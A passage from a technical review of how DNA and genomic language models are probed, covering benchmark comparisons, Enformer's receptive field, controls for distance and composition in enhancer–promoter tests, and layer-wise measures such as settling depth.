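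The inference is reasonable but depends on the number of labels. With tens of thousands of measured sequences, a supervised network can learn the common motifs from the labels, so a model that already represents them adds little. Zhang and Bowman's language model far outperformed the untrained network only when labels were scarce. Repeating the comparison with a few hundred labelled sequences would better test whether pretraining had made motifs easier to find. The fine-tuning results also support a milder conclusion, since fine-tuning brought the language models up to about the level of the best supervised network.

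Tang and colleagues also tested hidden states from Sei, a sequence-to-function model trained on 21,907 sets of laboratory measurements. These were clearly more useful for predicting expression than those of any DNA language model. Some test sequences may have been in Sei's training data, which would inflate its score. Still, it is plausible that training on measurements makes regulatory features easier to read from the hidden states than training to predict letters does.

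*DART-Eval* (2024), a benchmark of six DNA language models on regulatory DNA, reports similar results. Simpler supervised models trained from scratch matched or exceeded much larger language models, even when the language models were fine-tuned. The language models were particularly bad at predicting the effect of changing a letter in the sequence. Methods that used their output probabilities generally did better than those that used their hidden states.

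*Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) argues that pretraining adds so little because DNA is too unpredictable. If the surrounding sequence reveals little about a hidden letter, the model never learns a confident distribution, and different models disagree. According to Papernotes, a version of HyenaDNA that reads single nucleotides reached a training loss of 1.180, which equals 1.70 bits per letter if the loss is in natural logarithms. Guessing evenly among the four letters would give a loss of 2 bits.

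The same experiment shows that predictability cannot be the whole explanation. An otherwise identical HyenaDNA with 6-mer tokens had a slightly higher loss (1.215), but its mean MCC after fine-tuning was 0.326, compared with 0.139 for the single-nucleotide version. The small difference in loss may mean nothing, because losses with different tokens are comparable only if both are calculated per letter.

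### Stable rankings do not identify what is encoded

In *GENEB*, Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026) compared 40 models on 100 tasks by fitting logistic regression to mean-pooled states. To check whether the results depended on using a linear probe, they repeated the comparison for 11 models and 13 tasks using a network probe with 256 hidden units. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.964 across the 143 model-task pairs, and the top five models were the same.

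Some of that agreement comes from differences between tasks rather than between models. Both probes do well on coding sequence and poorly on methylation in *E. coli*, which raises the correlation regardless of how they rank the models. Within single tasks, the correlation ranged from −0.08 to 0.98, with a median of 0.855. The strength of the penalty on the linear probe's weights mattered more than the hidden layer. When Ledneva and colleagues varied it using all the training data, the correlation between model rankings averaged 0.766 and fell as low as 0.436. By comparison, the models' average scores under the linear and network probes had a correlation of 0.973.

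Even perfect agreement between linear and network probes would not show what the models encode. If every model in the ranking preserved GC content, some more clearly than others, both kinds of probe would put the models in the same order on every task where GC content helps, without either detecting a motif. All 40 entries are trained networks, so the ranking has no k-mer classifier or untrained copy to show how much of a score requires training.

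There are hints that composition contributes. With a single labelled example per class, the average MCC over all categories fell from 0.488 to 0.106, about a fifth of its full value, while promoter tasks kept 39% of theirs. Ledneva and colleagues attribute the promoter result to broad signals such as GC content and k-mer enrichment, as Datta and colleagues had done earlier to explain why frozen models do so well on promoters.

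*GENEB* also supports what Tang and colleagues found with Sei. Enformer, another sequence-to-function model, had the highest MCC on transcription factor binding, at 0.698, compared with 0.647 for the best DNA language model. *GENEB* did not test NTv3 or Evo 2, the two extremes of Civale and colleagues' table, because Ledneva and colleagues had no access to NTv3's weights and lacked the hardware for Evo 2. Ledneva and colleagues describe NTv3 as modelling sequence and function jointly, whereas Civale and colleagues mention only training on masked DNA. If the version Civale and colleagues tested was also trained on laboratory measurements, its lead would be weaker evidence for DNA language modelling.

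### AT content and motif position

Composition can also dominate what a model outputs. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* uses *E. coli* promoters, in which the transcription machinery recognises TTGACA and, about 17 letters later, TATAAT. Mutating TATAAT to TGTAAT weakens the promoter. An AT-rich stretch before TTGACA and a TGT just before the mutated motif can compensate, but they have no effect in the wrong place.

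The benchmark compares the probabilities that a model assigns to pairs of synthetic 100-letter sequences. One score is the share of pairs in which the compensated promoter is more probable than the broken one. The other is the share in which the compensated promoter is more probable than a scrambled version that has the same letters but puts the AT-rich stretch in the wrong place. Chance is 0.5 for both.

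| Model | Compensated above broken | Compensated above scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Evo 2 (1B) | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Nucleotide Transformer (500M) | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| GROVER | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Caduceus | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Weight matrices with distance rules | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Weight matrices without positions | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Only HyenaDNA's score of 0.63 is significantly above chance after correction for multiple tests, and a simple motif scorer that ignores position does just as well. The paper concludes from these scores, and from the correlations with AT content described earlier for three of the models, that the models have learned to treat AT-rich sequence as promoter-like but have not learned the rules about position.

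The HyenaDNA data suggest that part of this effect arises because sequences with an unbalanced composition are easier to predict. Random letters that are 80% A and T have an entropy of 1.72 bits each, compared with 2 bits when all four letters are equally common. Over the 88 background letters, a model that only adjusted to each sequence's composition would gain about 17 units of log-probability. HyenaDNA's score for intact promoters rose by 23 units between 50% and 80% AT. The score fell by almost 3 units between 30% and 40% AT, as expected if imbalance makes sequences easier to predict, whereas a general preference for AT would have raised it.

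Some of the paper's more striking claims rest on small differences. It reports that Evo 2 and Caduceus score sequences higher when the AT-rich stretch is in the wrong place, by 0.55 and 0.75 units respectively. Each position was tested with 30 sequences. If the scores vary as much as HyenaDNA's, with a standard deviation of about 4, and the backgrounds are independent, the standard error of such a difference would be about 1. Both results would then be compatible with no true difference.

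The choice of organism also makes the models more likely to fail. HyenaDNA, Caduceus and this version of the Nucleotide Transformer were trained on human DNA. The paper describes GROVER as trained on bacteria, but Ledneva and colleagues list it as a human model. Evo 2's 0.46 is the most informative result in the table because Evo 2 is the only one of the five models that there is good reason to expect has learned how bacterial promoters are laid out.

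The paper also claims that scale makes the bias worse, citing a correlation with AT content of 0.96 in Evo 2, which has a billion parameters, and 0.78 in HyenaDNA, which has 6.6 million. The two models also differ in architecture and training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Comparing several sizes of one model, all trained on the same genomes, could isolate it.

These are all output scores, so a middle layer could still represent the distance between the two motifs. This is only a possibility, since *DART-Eval* found outputs more informative than hidden states in general, but the benchmark's own sequences would allow a test. Compensated and scrambled promoters contain the same letters, so if a probe separated them at some layer, on backgrounds it had not been trained on, that layer would contain information about arrangement that the output scores miss. Attributing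 this information to training would also require showing that a probe on an untrained copy of the model fails the same test.

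## Local motifs and distant regulation in different layers

Early convolutional layers combine only neighbouring letters, so distant interactions can appear only in later layers, whatever the model learns. To interpret a layer curve, a researcher therefore has to know how much of the sequence one position can depend on at each depth.

### How far one position reaches

Enformer, which did best on transcription factor binding in *GENEB*, is a convenient example because its design is public. Avsec, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Effective gene expression prediction from sequence by integrating long-range interactions*. The model passes an input of 196,608 letters through seven convolutional blocks, each of which ends by pooling pairs of neighbouring positions into one, and then through 11 attention layers.

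If a position depends on $r$ letters and neighbouring positions are $j$ letters apart, a convolution of width $w$ raises $r$ by $(w-1)j$. Pooling two positions into one raises $r$ by $j$ and doubles $j$. According to the documentation of CREsted, a software library that includes a replica of Enformer, the replica's first convolution has a width of 15 and the other six have a width of 5.

| After | Letters per position | Letters one position can depend on |
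|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 2 | 16 |
| Block 2 | 4 | 26 |
| Block 3 | 8 | 46 |
| Block 4 | 16 | 86 |
| Block 5 | 32 | 166 |
| Block 6 | 64 | 326 |
| Block 7 | 128 | 646 |
| Attention layer 1 | 128 | 196,608 |

Nearly all motifs fit within the receptive field of the second block. After the seventh block, a position still covers only its own 128 letters and about 260 on either side. An enhancer 10,000 letters from a promoter is 78 positions away at that point, so the promoter's hidden state can't contain any information about it. The first attention layer removes this limit.

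Adding more blocks of the same kind would extend the reach but make each position coarser. After $n$ blocks, each position stands for $2^n$ letters and draws on $5 \times 2^n + 6$, about five times as many. Reaching 10,000 letters in both directions would take 12 blocks, and each position would then stand for 4,096 letters, which is too coarse to separate an enhancer from its surroundings. Basenji2, Enformer's predecessor, instead used convolutions with gaps between the letters they combine, and reached about 20,000 letters. Avsec and colleagues estimate that 47% of high-confidence enhancer–gene pairs lie within that distance, and 84% within the 100,000 letters that Enformer can cover.

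The architecture does not determine which of the 11 attention layers brings in information from the enhancer, so only the order among those layers can be evidence about training.

In a pure transformer, such as DNABERT or the Nucleotide Transformer, any ordering by depth has to be learned. But the common ones take at most about 12,000 letters of DNA. The models that take sequences long enough to include most of the distant enhancers (Caduceus, HyenaDNA and Evo 2) have other designs, some of which can also carry information a long way in one step. The cleanest design for studying depth can therefore be used only over short distances.

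AlphaGenome expands the sequence again after its attention layers. According to the code documentation of alphagenome-pytorch, a reimplementation, each expanding block has a skip connection that passes on states directly from an earlier layer. A probe that finds a motif near the output may therefore be reading a copy from the early convolutions.

### Motifs in the early layers

The belief that early layers learn motifs is older than DNA language models. Liu, Zeng and Gifford (2019), in *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks*, state as a general fact about genomics that lower convolutional filters capture short motifs and upper layers learn the "grammar" that combines them. One of their examples shows how easily a network's design can produce this division. They labelled artificial sequences positive if CAGGTC occurred together with exactly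 one of two other six-letter patterns. Their network had a single convolutional layer with filters eight letters wide, so only the layer above could combine patterns at unrelated positions.

In *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, Koo and Eddy (2019) tested this belief. They implanted one to five known motifs, from a set of 12, in random 200-letter sequences, and trained networks with two convolutional layers to predict which motifs were present. They varied the width of the 30 first-layer filters and how many positions that layer pooled into one, and compared the filters with the implanted motifs.

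| Filter width | Positions pooled | AUROC | Filters that match an implanted motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 2 | 0.966 | 0.7% |
| 19 | 4 | 0.955 | 12.7% |
| 19 | 10 | 0.964 | 97.3% |
| 19 | 25 | 0.973 | 98.0% |
| 9 | 25 | 0.958 | 98.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.968 | 0% |
| 3 | 50 | 0.648 | 0% |

With fine pooling, the second layer still receives information about how the pieces found by the first layer are arranged, so the first layer needs to detect only parts of motifs. Coarse pooling discards that arrangement, so the first layer has to detect whole motifs or the network fails, as it did with three-letter filters. The 19-letter filters were all long enough to detect whole motifs in the first layer, and the networks that used them were about equally accurate, but which layer first represented whole motifs depended on the pooling.

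Enformer pools only two positions at a time, so its first layer may also contain mostly motif fragments. This is a guess, because Enformer has far more filters and learns how to pool. But the result suggests that two networks can do the same job equally well even if one represents motifs at layer 1 and the other at layer 2.

Koo and Eddy's experiment also showed that a filter's resemblance to a known motif is weak evidence that the network has learned a relevant one. With 19-letter filters and pooling by two, 24% of the filters matched some motif in the JASPAR database, but fewer than 1% matched a motif that was in the data.

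The more recent evidence comes from Borzoi, a sequence-to-function model that combines convolutions with attention. *Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models via sparse autoencoder decomposition* (2025) describes sparse autoencoders trained on Borzoi's early convolutional layers. A sparse autoencoder represents each hidden state using a few features from a large learned dictionary. Many of these features corresponded to motifs for transcription factors or RNA-binding proteins, and others to transposable elements. Comparing the features with motif databases yielded hundreds of significant matches.

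This is good evidence that motif-like features exist early in Borzoi, since no probe was fitted to motif labels. It doesn't show that motifs are clearer there than in later layers, because the study covers only the early ones. The matches also come from motif databases, where Koo and Eddy found many irrelevant hits. An early feature for a transposable element probably detects a short piece of it, since many such elements are hundreds of letters long.

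### Enhancers in Enformer

To test whether Enformer uses distant enhancers, Avsec and colleagues used data from two experiments with CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), which silences a chosen stretch of DNA in living cells. The experiments silenced more than 10,000 candidate enhancers in a leukaemia cell line and recorded which genes changed expression. A candidate counts as validated if silencing it changed a gene's expression.

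Avsec and colleagues scored each enhancer–gene pair in three ways: the gradient of the predicted expression with respect to the enhancer's letters, the attention weight from the gene's start to the enhancer, and the change in predicted expression when random letters replaced the enhancer. At almost every distance, Enformer's scores identified validated pairs better than Basenji2's. They were about as good as the ABC score, even though Enformer takes only DNA sequence as input, while the ABC score combines laboratory measurements of an enhancer's activity with how often it touches the promoter.

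Attention also reflected the boundaries between folded domains of the chromosome, across which enhancers rarely act. In 1,500 sequences centred on such a boundary, attention to the boundary was higher, and attention across it lower, than in other sequences.

These results make it plausible that Enformer represents some distant regulation, but they do not show which layers represent it. Avsec and colleagues averaged the attention weights over all 11 layers and all eight heads in each layer before comparing them with enhancers or boundaries. Keeping the layers separate would have taken little extra work and would have come much closer to showing where distant regulation is represented.

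In *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters...*, Karollus, Mauermeier and Gagneur (2023) masked the outer parts of Enformer's input to measure how much they contribute to its predictions of expression for held-out genes. With only the 1,001 letters around the start of a gene, Enformer explained about two thirds as much variance as it did with the full input. Widening the window to about 40,000 letters helped substantially, but the outermost two thirds of the input added only about 1% of the total.

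This is partly biological, because strong enhancers tend to be close to their genes. But about a quarter of the validated enhancers within Enformer's range are in its outermost two thirds. Karollus and colleagues therefore shuffled the letters of 522 validated enhancers and recorded how much the predicted expression changed. The median predicted change was about 4%, compared with about 20% in the laboratory. Noisy experiments are more likely to validate enhancers whose effects they overestimate, so the true gap may be smaller than fivefold. That bias alone is unlikely to explain why the predicted effect shrinks in proportion to distance while the measured effect does not.

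They also moved validated enhancers to new positions and changed nothing else. The median predicted effect was 16% when the enhancer was 3,000 letters from the gene, 10% at 10,000 and about 1% at the edge of the input.

Karollus and colleagues suspect that the training data cause the problem. Sequences that look like enhancers are spread evenly around genes, but those that act on a given gene are concentrated near it. At greater distances from the gene, there are more false candidates for each real one, so ignoring all the distant candidates becomes a reasonable strategy for the model.

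The two studies are compatible, because a model can rank true pairs above false ones while predicting tiny effects for all of them. Karollus and colleagues recovered half of the validated enhancers only by accepting predicted effects as small as 3%. A probe could likewise detect a weak but consistent trace of an enhancer in the promoter's hidden state, and we could then infer little from its accuracy about how strongly the enhancer affects the prediction.

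### Dependencies between nucleotides

DNA language models do not predict expression, so researchers need another way to find relations between distant positions. Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements*, change one letter and measure how the model's predictions change elsewhere. The dependency of position $j$ on position $i$ is

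$$D_{ij} = \max_{a,b} \left| \log \frac{\text{odds}(x_j = b \mid x_i \to a)}{\text{odds}(x_j = b \mid x)} \right|,$$

where $a$ runs over the three other letters at position $i$, and $b$ over all four letters at position $j$. Plotting $D_{ij}$ for every pair gives a map of the sequence.

Motifs appear on the map as dense blocks along the diagonal, because changing one letter of a binding site affects the predictions for all the others. Runs of repeated A or T do not form such blocks, although the model predicts their letters just as confidently. In yeast, a score based on these blocks identified bound nucleotides about as well as position weight matrices did, even though those matrices had helped to define the correct answers. The score also partly separated bound copies of a motif from unbound ones, which a lookup of the motif alone cannot do.

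Off-diagonal blocks in the map link separate elements. In a fruit-fly promoter, the map connected the TATA box (a motif that helps to position the transcription machinery) with the motif at the start of transcription. In yeast introns, it connected the donor with the acceptor. Donor–acceptor dependencies were stronger than those between donors and AG decoys in the same intron, and than those between random positions the same distance apart. *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star* reports similar links between splice sites, coding regions and binding sites in another DNA language model.

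The comparison at equal distance matters because dependencies generally weaken with distance. *DNA language models provide a map of nucleotide and cis-regulatory code interactions*, a related conference abstract by Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues, reported that most dependencies follow a power law. Almost any set of nearby pairs would therefore show stronger dependencies than random pairs.

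The "distant" relations here span modest distances. The main models in the 2025 study learned from stretches of about 2,000 letters before the start of genes, and yeast introns are short. None of the examples is an enhancer acting on a promoter tens of thousands of letters away. The maps come from the models' outputs, so they show that a relation affects the prediction but not in which layer it arises. REDIAL, which measures the same kind of change in the hidden states of RNA models, could show the layer.

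### What longer inputs have changed

Newer models accept much longer sequences than Enformer, so they can include many enhancers that it could not. *MUSS* (2026) lists 524,000 letters for Borzoi, and AlphaGenome and Evo 2 accept about twice as many. *NT v3* (2025) credits state-space layers and long convolutions with extending language models to such lengths at single-nucleotide resolution. *MUSS*, like Ledneva and colleagues, describes NTv3 as a joint model of sequence and function.

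Enformer showed that a model with a longer input does not necessarily use it better. *GeneZip* (2026) describes a model that compresses some parts of the sequence more than others. In one test, the model receives 450,000 letters of input and predicts which CRISPRi-tested enhancers act on which genes. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve. Random guessing would score the fraction of enhancer–gene pairs in which the enhancer does act on the gene.

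| Where the model keeps fine detail | Score |
|---|---|
| Learned compression without region types | 0.225 |
| Mainly promoters and genes | 0.375 |
| Evenly everywhere | 0.390 |
| Promoters and distant non-coding regions | 0.489 |
| Broader regulatory regions | 0.505 |

All five versions of the model could reach the enhancers, but the score more than doubled when the model kept more detail where enhancers tend to be. A probe on a heavily compressed layer may therefore fail because compression has merged the enhancer with neighbouring sequence. A classifier given only the distance between enhancer and gene would provide a baseline for judging these scores.

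Another comparison suggests that newer models may improve little on older ones when distance is not involved. In *BEND 2.0* (2026), models choose among artificial enhancers designed to be active in some cell types and inactive in others. The improvement over random choice was 0.707 for AlphaGenome, 0.700 for Enformer and 0.482 for NTv3. A linear probe on AlphaGenome's frozen hidden states reached 0.833, so those states contained usable information that was harder to get from the model's own outputs. Even so, the average quality of the chosen enhancers stayed slightly below zero on the benchmark's scale, compared with +0.673 when one laboratory measurement was used to choose enhancers and a repeat was used to score them.

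### The 10,000-letter horizon

Baranwal, Baranwal and Tandon (2026) report a sharp limit on distance in *The Dark Regulome*. They studied 30,448 non-coding elements around 92 genes related to brain tumours, using Caduceus, HyenaDNA and Enformer. For the two language models, they replaced each element with the placeholder N and measured the change in

$$\bar\ell(x) = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{i \in R} \log p(x_i \mid \text{context}),$$

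where $R$ contains all positions within 10,000 letters of the gene's start. Elements inside that distance changed the score by 0.21 on average in Caduceus, and elements beyond it by less than 0.001. Baranwal and colleagues call this a regulatory horizon and say that it survived every control they applied.

The horizon falls exactly at the edge of the scored region. The paper's robustness check, which varied the scored distance around the start of 32 of the genes, suggests that this is not a coincidence.

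| Scored distance on each side | Average effect of near elements relative to far ones |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21,197 times |
| 10,000 | 464 times |
| 20,000 | 4.7 times |
| 50,000 | 1.2 times |
| Whole input | 0.85 times |

When the scored region includes the far elements, the contrast disappears. An element inside the region contributes its own positions to the average, and those positions now contain N. The size of the effect fits this explanation. Across all classes of element, the score fell by between 0.937 and 0.960 for every 1,000 letters replaced. With 20,001 positions in the average, that is about 19 units of log-probability per replaced letter. Guessing evenly among four letters gives a log-probability of −1.39 per position, so worse predictions for the neighbours can hardly account for the drop, but a near-zero probability for the symbol N could. Replacing elements with random or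 shuffled letters instead of N gave similar rankings, but the score still included the replaced positions.

For the two language models, the horizon comes mostly from how it was measured. The near-zero effect of more distant elements is informative but does not rule out regulation. If removing an enhancer changed the log-probability of 20 promoter letters by one unit each, the average would change by only 0.001.

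Enformer's score was the change in predicted expression in 896 letters around the gene's start, which avoids most of this problem. The score declined more gradually with distance, in line with what Karollus and colleagues found.

Removing a sequence changes a language model's probabilities whenever that sequence helped to predict its surroundings, whether or not it regulates anything. In the study, Caduceus and HyenaDNA shared 76 of their 100 highest-scoring elements, where chance would give about one. Of these shared elements, 91% were transposable elements, with an average length of 1,168 letters. Enformer's top 100 were mostly promoters and nearby enhancers, with an average length of 292 letters, and included none of the top 100 from either language model. A simple classifier given an element's length, GC content, distance and broad type could identify Caduceus's top tenth with an AUROC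 of 0.985.

Baranwal and colleagues rightly warn against treating agreement between two language models as biological evidence. But if the score mainly counts replaced letters, that agreement reflects length more than predictability. After correction for length, distance, GC content and 4-mer diversity, the correlation between an element's score and its presence in a catalogue of regulatory elements was −0.018 for Caduceus and 0.015 for HyenaDNA. For Enformer it was −0.100, which they interpret as a remaining regulatory signal. Its magnitude is below the 0.15 they had required in advance, and the negative sign would mean that catalogued elements had smaller remaining effects.

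About 8% of each model's top 100 elements contained a variant known to be associated with the same gene's expression in the brain, over three times the share expected from randomly drawn elements. However, the random elements were not matched for length or distance from the gene. Longer elements contain more variants, and variants associated with expression cluster near genes, so this result needs length and distance controls too.

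### Distance as a shortcut

In *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2026) tested how well distance alone separates positive from negative enhancer–promoter pairs. They collected 14,734 pairs that had been tested with CRISPRi, of which 661 were positive, and scored them in several ways. They then matched each positive pair with up to five negative pairs at nearly the same distance, usually within about 12%, and recalculated the AUROC.

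| Score | All pairs | Distance-matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse distance | 0.877 | 0.524 |
| ChromFound similarity | 0.868 | 0.533 |
| Approximate ABC score | 0.918 | 0.735 |
| Chromatin activity of the enhancer | 0.782 | 0.798 |

The similarity score compares ChromFound's internal vectors for the two members of a pair. On all pairs it scores well but no better than distance, and both fall almost to chance after matching. With at most 661 positives, the standard error of a matched score near 0.5 is at least 0.012, which is larger than the difference between 0.524 and 0.533. ChromFound learns from which stretches of DNA are open in single cells, not from the DNA sequence, so this result is not direct evidence about DNA models. However, any model could use the distance shortcut, because it is present in the labels.

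It is especially dangerous for layer sweeps. Enformer calculates its attention weights as

$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left( \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{K}} + q_i \cdot r_{i-j} + u \cdot k_j + v \cdot r_{i-j} \right),$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key vectors of length $K$, $r_{i-j}$ encodes the distance and direction between the two positions, and $u$ and $v$ are learned vectors. The last term depends on distance alone, whatever the letters are.

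The convolutional blocks have no comparable signal, apart from effects near the ends of the input. A probe on pairs of states could therefore perform poorly throughout the convolutional blocks and improve sharply once attention makes distance readable. The curve would look like the expected transition from motifs to regulation, and the probe could reach an AUROC as high as 0.877 without any information about enhancers. If the gene's start is always at the centre of the input, even a probe on the enhancer's state alone could use the enhancer's position in this way. Khire and colleagues divided their protein probes by separation to deal with the same problem.

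A probe can still use a different shortcut when distance is matched. The enhancer's chromatin activity scored 0.798 after matching, although it is a property of the enhancer alone. A probe that recognises active enhancers could do as well without any information about which promoter they act on.

### A valid test of depth

To show that a model represents local motifs in earlier layers than distant regulation, a study would need a motif task of comparable difficulty and an enhancer–promoter task with the following controls:

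1. **Distance-matched pairs.** Every positive pair has negatives at nearly the same distance and in the same direction. Where possible, the negatives reuse the same enhancer with a promoter it does not affect, so that recognising active enhancers is not enough.
2. **Composition-matched sequences.** Positive and negative pairs have similar GC content and k-mer frequencies, both in the elements and around them, for the reasons that apply to k-mer controls in general.
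3. **The same probe at every layer.** Type, penalty and capacity stay fixed. In CREsted's replica of Enformer, the width grows from 768 to 1,536 over the convolutional blocks, so the states need projecting to a common size. They also need pooling to a common length, because one position stands for two letters after the first block and 128 after the last.
4. **A comparison with the distant element removed.** The researcher shuffles the enhancer while preserving its short k-mers, runs the model again and takes the promoter's state from this second run. The enhancer's state still comes from the first run.

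The last comparison tests whether the model or the probe connects the enhancer to the promoter. If the score stays the same, the probe has only matched two local descriptions, perhaps because certain motifs often occur together in true pairs. If the score falls, information about the enhancer had reached the promoter's state. Shuffling the matched negative elements as well shows how much any disturbance at that distance would change the score.

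In Enformer, removing an enhancer more than about 260 letters from the promoter's position cannot change the promoter's state before the first attention layer, so any effect measured there indicates an error in the procedure. For the attention layers, running the same test on an untrained copy would show how much of the pattern comes from the architecture.

No published study appears to meet all these conditions. The closest studies each cover part of the design, and none reports its enhancer or dependency results by layer.

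| Study | Control for distance | Control for composition | Change to the distant element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avsec and colleagues | separate distance ranges | none | random letters |
| Karollus and colleagues | in one analysis; also moved enhancers | shuffling keeps letter counts | shuffled |
| Tomaz da Silva and colleagues | matched pairs | none | one letter at a time |
| Baranwal and colleagues | statistical correction | statistical correction | N, shuffled or random letters |
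| Zhang and colleagues | matched pairs | none | none |

The main practical obstacle is the small number of labelled pairs. With 661 positives and up to five negatives for each, the matched set contains at most 3,966 pairs. Two joined Enformer states have 3,072 numbers, and a linear probe of that size can typically fit random labels for more than 6,000 points. Projecting each state to 50 numbers would reduce this to about 200 points. Even then, with a standard error of about 0.012, the study could detect a large jump between layers but could not rank neighbouring attention layers whose scores differ by 0.01.

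## Reading layers without task-trained probes

Labelled enhancer–promoter pairs are so scarce that a probe can memorise them. Some researchers avoid this problem by not fitting a classifier to the hidden states. They calculate a number from the states, as Teng and colleagues did for RNA with REDIAL, or from the model's outputs, as Tomaz da Silva and colleagues did with dependency maps. They then compare that number between different kinds of site.

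A number read from a layer without a task-trained probe cannot reflect memorised labels, but it can still reflect base composition, the identity of a single letter, or mixing that random weights would also produce. It also depends on labels again if a researcher uses them to choose a layer, a threshold or a feature.

### Settling depth

In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) devised a measure called settling depth for language models that reason in text. They apply the model's output matrix to the hidden state after each layer, which gives a provisional probability for every possible next token. A token settles at the first layer where these probabilities come close to the final ones. Words such as "and" often settle early, while the results of sums settle late. When they grouped a model's answers by the share of late-settling tokens, groups with a larger share were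 usually more accurate. They therefore treat late settling as a sign of more computation.

Cho, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *GDTR*, adapted the measure to DNA by comparing hidden states instead of output probabilities. For the letter at position $t$, the calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model and store the hidden state $h_t^{(\ell)}$ after every layer $\ell$.
2. Take the state after the model's final normalisation as the reference, $r_t$.
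3. Calculate the distance $D_{t,\ell}$ between $h_t^{(\ell)}$ and $r_t$ at each layer.
4. Find the first layer at which the distance is no greater than a threshold $g$:

$$c(t) = \min\{\ell : D_{t,\ell} \le g\}.$$

In the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2, which has 32 layers, splice donors and acceptors settled about two layers earlier than introns and coding sequence. Cohen's $d$, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, was −0.43, so the standard deviation must be nearly five layers and the two groups overlap heavily. If settling depths are roughly normally distributed, a random splice site settles before a random position from the other group only 62% of the time. For enhancer-like elements, $d$ was −0.19, which corresponds to 55%. Cho and colleagues calibrated the measure on chromosome 22 and retained 94.6% of the effect on chromosome 17. This shows that the effect is not specific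 to one chromosome, but an effect caused by differences in sequence composition would carry over just as well.

They also found that editing the GT at the centre of a donor made the donor settle later, while shuffling the sequence around an intact motif made it settle 3.18 layers earlier. They conclude that detecting a motif and integrating it with its surroundings are separable processes in the model.

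### What early settling means

Each position's distance from its final state is zero at the last layer by construction, so every position settles eventually, even if the network has learned nothing. If each of 32 layers adds an independent random vector of the same length, the cosine similarity between the state after layer $\ell$ and the final state is about $\sqrt{\ell/32}$. With a similarity threshold of 0.8, every position then settles at layer 21. The settling depth is therefore uninformative on its own. Differences in depth between positions can be informative, but an untrained copy of Evo 2 might show some of them too.

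A position's state can also come close to its final value and then move away again. Chen and colleagues tried to make their definition stricter by replacing the current distance with the smallest distance so far, but this has no effect because both first reach the threshold at the same layer. With distances of 0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 and a threshold of 0.5, both versions give layer 2, although the state stays close to its final value only from layer 5. A stricter definition would require the distance to remain below the threshold in every later layer.

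The flank-shuffle result makes it hard to interpret early settling as early recognition of a functional site. A GT in scrambled surroundings is unlikely to be a working donor, yet it settles earlier than a real one. A simpler explanation is that shuffled letters are little help in predicting what comes next, so the later layers have little to add. Shuffling the sequence around GT pairs that are not donors would test this. If those pairs also settled about three layers earlier, the shift would be unrelated to splicing.

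Predictability could also affect the comparison between splice sites and other positions. The prediction at a position might settle in an early layer because the next letter is obvious, or because the model assigns nearly equal probabilities to all four letters, which *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* argues is common in DNA. Researchers should therefore compare splice sites with positions where the final prediction is equally uncertain.

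Comparisons between splice sites and other positions should match nucleotides, because nearly all splice sites are GT or AG. If Evo 2's predictions settle at earlier layers for G than for C, for any reason, splice sites will appear to settle early. Using decoys from the same genes, meaning GTs and AGs that are not splice sites, would remove this difference.

Evo 2 is autoregressive, so shuffling the letters after a donor's GT cannot change the settling depth at the GT. The flank test therefore covers only the exon side of donors. It is better suited to acceptors because the intron, which contains the other signals that help define an acceptor, comes before the AG.

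The reference state is also questionable, because Robson and Ioannidis found that linear probes do badly on the last layers of this model. Settling measures how soon a state resembles one specialised for predicting letters, but the state may be most informative about biology at a different point.

Rounding can distort the distances too. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) examined Evo 1, which also has 32 layers, in the low-precision number format these models normally use. The format stores only seven binary digits after the leading 1, so the numbers it can represent between 512 and 1,024 are four apart, and adding 1 to one of them changes nothing. The study found a sharp boundary at layer 11, where states stopped meeting its criteria for moderate size, varied directions and reproducibility, and it recommends using layer 10. If Evo 2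 has a similar boundary, some positions may seem to settle only because rounding hides small updates.

Cho and colleagues also recorded the layer at which a mutation changes the hidden states most. They used variants from ClinVar, a public database of human variants and their clinical significance, and compared six classes defined by the effect on the gene's product. The classes differed ($p = 3.0 \times 10^{-10}$), and synonymous variants, which leave the protein unchanged, peaked at the deepest layers. A $p$-value this small can come from a small difference. With 3,000 variants, for example, it would arise if class explained less than 2% of the variation in rank. Most synonymous variants change the third letter of a codon, whereas most variants that alter the protein change the first or second. Comparing variants at the same codon position would show whether the model responds to the effect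 on the protein or only to the position in the codon.

### The size of the change at a mutated position

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Representative vs. Load-bearing Layers*, reduced each layer to a single number. They took 8,008 single-letter ClinVar variants and ran the normal and mutated sequences through two models, the 500-million-parameter Nucleotide Transformer v2 and the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2. At the token $v$ that contains the variant, they measured the length of the change in the hidden state:

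$$s_\ell = \left\lVert h_v^{(\ell)}(x_{\text{mutated}}) - h_v^{(\ell)}(x_{\text{normal}}) \right\rVert_2.$$

They then looked for the most important layer in two ways. The *representative* layer is the one whose $s_\ell$ has the highest AUROC when used alone. They also trained a classifier on the values from all layers and removed one layer at a time. The *load-bearing* layer is the one whose removal lowers performance most.

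The representative layer was near the middle in both models. The load-bearing layer was somewhat shallower than the middle in the Nucleotide Transformer and deep in Evo 2. SHAP, which divides a classifier's prediction among its inputs, gave results consistent with the removal test.

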